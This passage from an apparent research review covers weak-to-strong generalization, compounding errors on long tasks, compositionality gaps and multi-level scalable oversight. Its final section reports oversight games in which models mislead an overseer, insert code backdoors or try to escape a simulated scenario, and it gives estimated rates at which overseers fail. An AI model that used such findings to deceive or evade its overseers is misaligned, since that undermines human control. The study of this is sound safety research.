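*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training models to give answers people prefer. A student with seven billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. The paper also reports that larger students gained more, but its example compares a seven-billion student supervised by a three-billion model with a three-billion student supervised by a 1.5-billion model, so the larger student also had a better supervisor.

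A weak supervisor can do less harm on tasks with many possible answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter student on mathematical problems, with labels from one of three supervisors. On test problems from a school mathematics competition, the supervisors scored 4%, 11% and 19%, and the student scored 18.9% before training. Training on the 11% supervisor's labels raised the student's score to 27.2%. Training on the weakest supervisor's labels raised it to 26.0%, almost as high as the 26.8% it reached with labels from the strongest, which was a copy of the student itself.

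One likely reason is that the student wrote its own solutions and earned reward only when its answer matched the label. If the label is a wrong number, few of the student's attempts will match it, so the student learns very little from the problem. But the student will often match a wrong yes-or-no verdict by chance and be rewarded for it. Verdicts on research reports are also yes-or-no, so errors in them are more dangerous than wrong numbers.

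A supervisor much weaker than the student may also be reliable only on easy items, which leaves the student to generalize to the hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested this kind of generalization with correct labels, so there were no supervisor errors to copy. The researchers sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Performance fell significantly as the training and test levels moved further apart. This held across model families and sizes, so a larger student doesn't automatically overcome the difficulty gap.

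Pretraining gives mixed results. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), models of different sizes each trained on 50 billion tokens, learning partly by matching another model's next-word predictions. Smaller teachers helped larger students on unfamiliar text and on later tasks. But with every smaller teacher, the eight-billion-parameter student got worse at predicting text like its training data. A developer who ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the weak teacher had helped.

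### More training on weak labels

The strongest evidence that copying gets worse with scale comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained "student" language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to match the predictions of "teacher" models, using up to 512 billion tokens. Some students predicted text better than their smaller teachers, but only while training was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again towards the teacher's, even when the student was far larger.

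This is the infinite-data argument in practice, but extra labels don't always do harm. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, the student can beat its supervisor in two separate ranges of label counts, so adding labels could turn a gain into a loss and then back into a gain. Their student is unregularized, and a regularized one may be able to use many more labels safely.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the error of a regularized student of this kind falls faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. Suppose the supervisor learns from n correctly labelled examples and its error shrinks like n^−0.25, while the student's shrinks like n^−0.5. Ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.01 at 10,000 examples. At 100 million, they are 0.01 and 0.0001,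 so the student's advantage has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Whether such an improvement is possible depends on what is wrong with the supervisor:

- If the supervisor is already tuned as well as possible, the student can't improve on its rate.
- If most of the supervisor's error comes from fitting noise in its training data, a student with the right size and regularization can always improve on the rate. In some cases it reaches the best rate any method could achieve, even though the supervisor's own error never shrinks.
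- If most of the supervisor's error comes from being too simple or too heavily regularized, the student can improve on the rate only in some settings.

In all these cases, the rate improves only if the supervisor is, in effect, the more flexible of the two models. The more restrained student then filters out noise that the supervisor had learned. This is very different from a powerful language model correcting a person with a blind spot. The reviewer's faith in reference lists looks more like the third case than the second, and the theory is least encouraging in the third. The theory also covers only a simple kind of regression.

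Reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards also seems to have a point after which more training stops helping. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested models with noisy rewards, with very little data, and with rewards derived from the model's own outputs. Training reward and test results rose together for a long time in models that generalized, while models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum were memorizing. Models whose written reasoning supported their answers tended to generalize, and training a small Llama model on worked reasoning beforehand made it generalize too. A fast rise in training reward may therefore be a useful warning sign that can be measured without correct labels.

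### How small gains lengthen a chain

For compounding, the simplest case is a chain of steps in which any mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and mistakes are independent, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. The length at which success falls to s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a chain's chance of success drops to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point allows a chain ten times as long because it removes nine-tenths of the mistakes. An organization that checks research would want far better odds than 50%, which requires a much shorter chain. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of success stays above 95% for only 51 steps.

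Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short benchmarks can hide large gains on long tasks. They tested this with a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure is a failure of execution.

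All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn but soon made mistakes. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without one. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same improvement.

Qwen3-32B lasted only fifteen turns. If it had kept up even 99% accuracy per turn, it would have lasted about 69. Its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, which breaks the formula's assumption that p is constant.

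### Errors that cause more errors

Part of the decline came from the text getting longer. To find out whether the model's own mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The model was less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers. They call this *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

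Larger models performed much better over many turns. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. But increasing model size did not fix self-conditioning, and seems to have made it worse. This is the clearest case of larger models being more prone to one form of compounding error.

Reasoning before answering stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to think step by step were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the answers in their history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history helped models without this training, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

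If each node in a decomposition tree runs in a fresh context, the history is removed, but the node also loses any benefit from a *correct* history. Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of eight predicted Checkers Jumping moves right, it usually stayed accurate for the rest. Compared with starting from nothing, seeing earlier work could therefore help a node if that work has been verified and hurt it if it hasn't.

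Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could make in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed six at most. With written reasoning, among models available in 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the chain formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

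### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Models can also fail to combine facts that they get right separately. A model may correctly answer who wrote a certain book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the book's author. In 2022, Press and colleagues defined the *compositionality gap* as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those where it gets each part right separately. They found that the gap persisted across GPT-3 models of different sizes.

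*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. Its main comparison used four tasks, including finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
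| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrinks with size, but by less and less, and it did not shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning seems to help more, although GPT-4o and o4-mini probably differ in other ways too.

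The remaining gap may have more to do with what models see in pretraining than with their size. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), fine-tuned models answered single-fact questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined two or three of the same facts. Larger models had the same problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the second step is the bottleneck, with larger models getting better at working out the intermediate answer but hardly better at using it.

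A decomposition tree avoids this problem by asking for the author and the birth year in separate questions. Distillation brings it back, because it trains a model to give the combined answer directly. If the compositionality gap carries over to evaluation, the distilled model could be worse than the tree even when it knows everything the helpers know. Letting the distilled model write out its reasoning should reduce the drop in accuracy, but would give up some of the speed distillation is meant to provide.

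### Larger tasks need larger trees

Better models make each node more reliable, but developers will also give them harder tasks. If each node in the tree of 121 questions is right 99.9% of the time, all of them are right 89% of the time, compared with 30% if each node is right 99% of the time. Splitting each of the final questions into three makes 364 questions and lowers the 89% to 69%. Another round makes 1,093 questions and lowers it to 34%, close to the 30% for the original tree with ten times the error rate per node.

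How fast the number of steps grows depends on the task. Nobody has a formula for this in research reports, but some puzzles have one. In the Towers of Hanoi, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and a model must roughly halve its error rate per move to keep the same chance of finishing without a mistake. In Checkers Jumping, n checkers of each colour take (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Going from 13 to 26 of each colour raises the number of moves from 195 to 728, so a model would need about a quarter of the error rate to have the same chance, if its mistakes were random.

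Extra depth does little harm in trees where g, the measure of how strongly errors pass upward, is below 1. But making such a tree wider can push g above 1. Suppose a mistake in any one subtask has a 25% chance of spoiling the answer above it, and each node adds a 1% error of its own. With three subtasks per node, g is 0.75 and the error bound never exceeds 4%. With five, g is 1.25 and the bound reaches about 8% after five levels and keeps rising. Widening is safe only if each subtask has less influence on the answer as the number of subtasks grows, as happens when the node averages their results.

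A stronger model can also shrink the tree by answering larger questions directly. Compounding therefore gets worse only if tasks grow faster than the model's reliability and the size of the questions it can handle. The chain formula can't show whether that will happen, because it assumes every step is equally hard, which was far from true in Checkers Jumping.

### Chains of overseers

Intermediate models can also narrow a wide gap in oversight, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how many levels such a chain should have. Adding levels makes each gap smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every level.

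They describe ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the rating of the model it oversees is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues give each model separate ratings for general ability and for each role in the oversight task. An overseer whose role rating is 400 points below its opponent's wins about one time in 11. Some tasks favour the overseer, so it would usually beat a model of the same general ability.

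A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, both roles benefit equally from general ability, and the task gives the overseer a head start of 400 points. With n equally spaced levels, the overseer leads by 400 − 800/n points at each level.

| Levels | Overseer's lead at each level | Chance that one level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
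|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Four levels are best. With more, the extra links lower the chance of success by more than the smaller gaps raise it. If the total gap doubles to 1,600 points, the best chain has eight levels and succeeds only 11% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that without a head start, a single level is best.

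The estimates of the real ratings come from four games played by language models. In one, a judge reads a debate between two models and decides which is right. The others involve finding a disguised player in the party game Mafia, spotting a backdoor in code, and stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of levels, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario.

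A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. All the rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger, and the rate for debate approaches 50%. The judge still got better with general ability while the debaters' success stayed flat, so debate has at least one property that a good oversight method needs. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

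Engels and colleagues projected these rates by measuring single levels and multiplying the results, which assumes that failures at different levels are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The models' roles in these games also require them to defeat or mislead the overseer, so the rates don't apply to honest mistakes. The trade-off still applies, because an honest mistake at one level can spoil the next level just as a successful deception can.

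The table summarizes the four kinds of scale. "Measured" means that experiments on trained models show the effect, "derived" means that it follows from a mathematical model, and "conjectured" means that only an argument supports it.

| What grows | Copied supervisor errors | Compounding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Fewer when the supervisor is a small model (measured); possibly more when it is a person (conjectured) | Longer reliable chains (measured), but no cure for self-conditioning without reasoning (measured) |
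| Gap between supervisor and student | Often more, though less so where wrong labels are hard to match by chance (measured) | Lower success for a chain of overseers, even with the best number of levels (derived) |
| Training on weak labels | More after some point (measured), which regularization may delay or prevent (derived) | More mistakes shared by every copy of the model in the next round (conjectured) |
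| Depth or width of the tree | Fewer if splitting breaks up the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, otherwise little change (conjectured) | More without limit if g is 1 or above, but bounded if g is below 1 (derived) |
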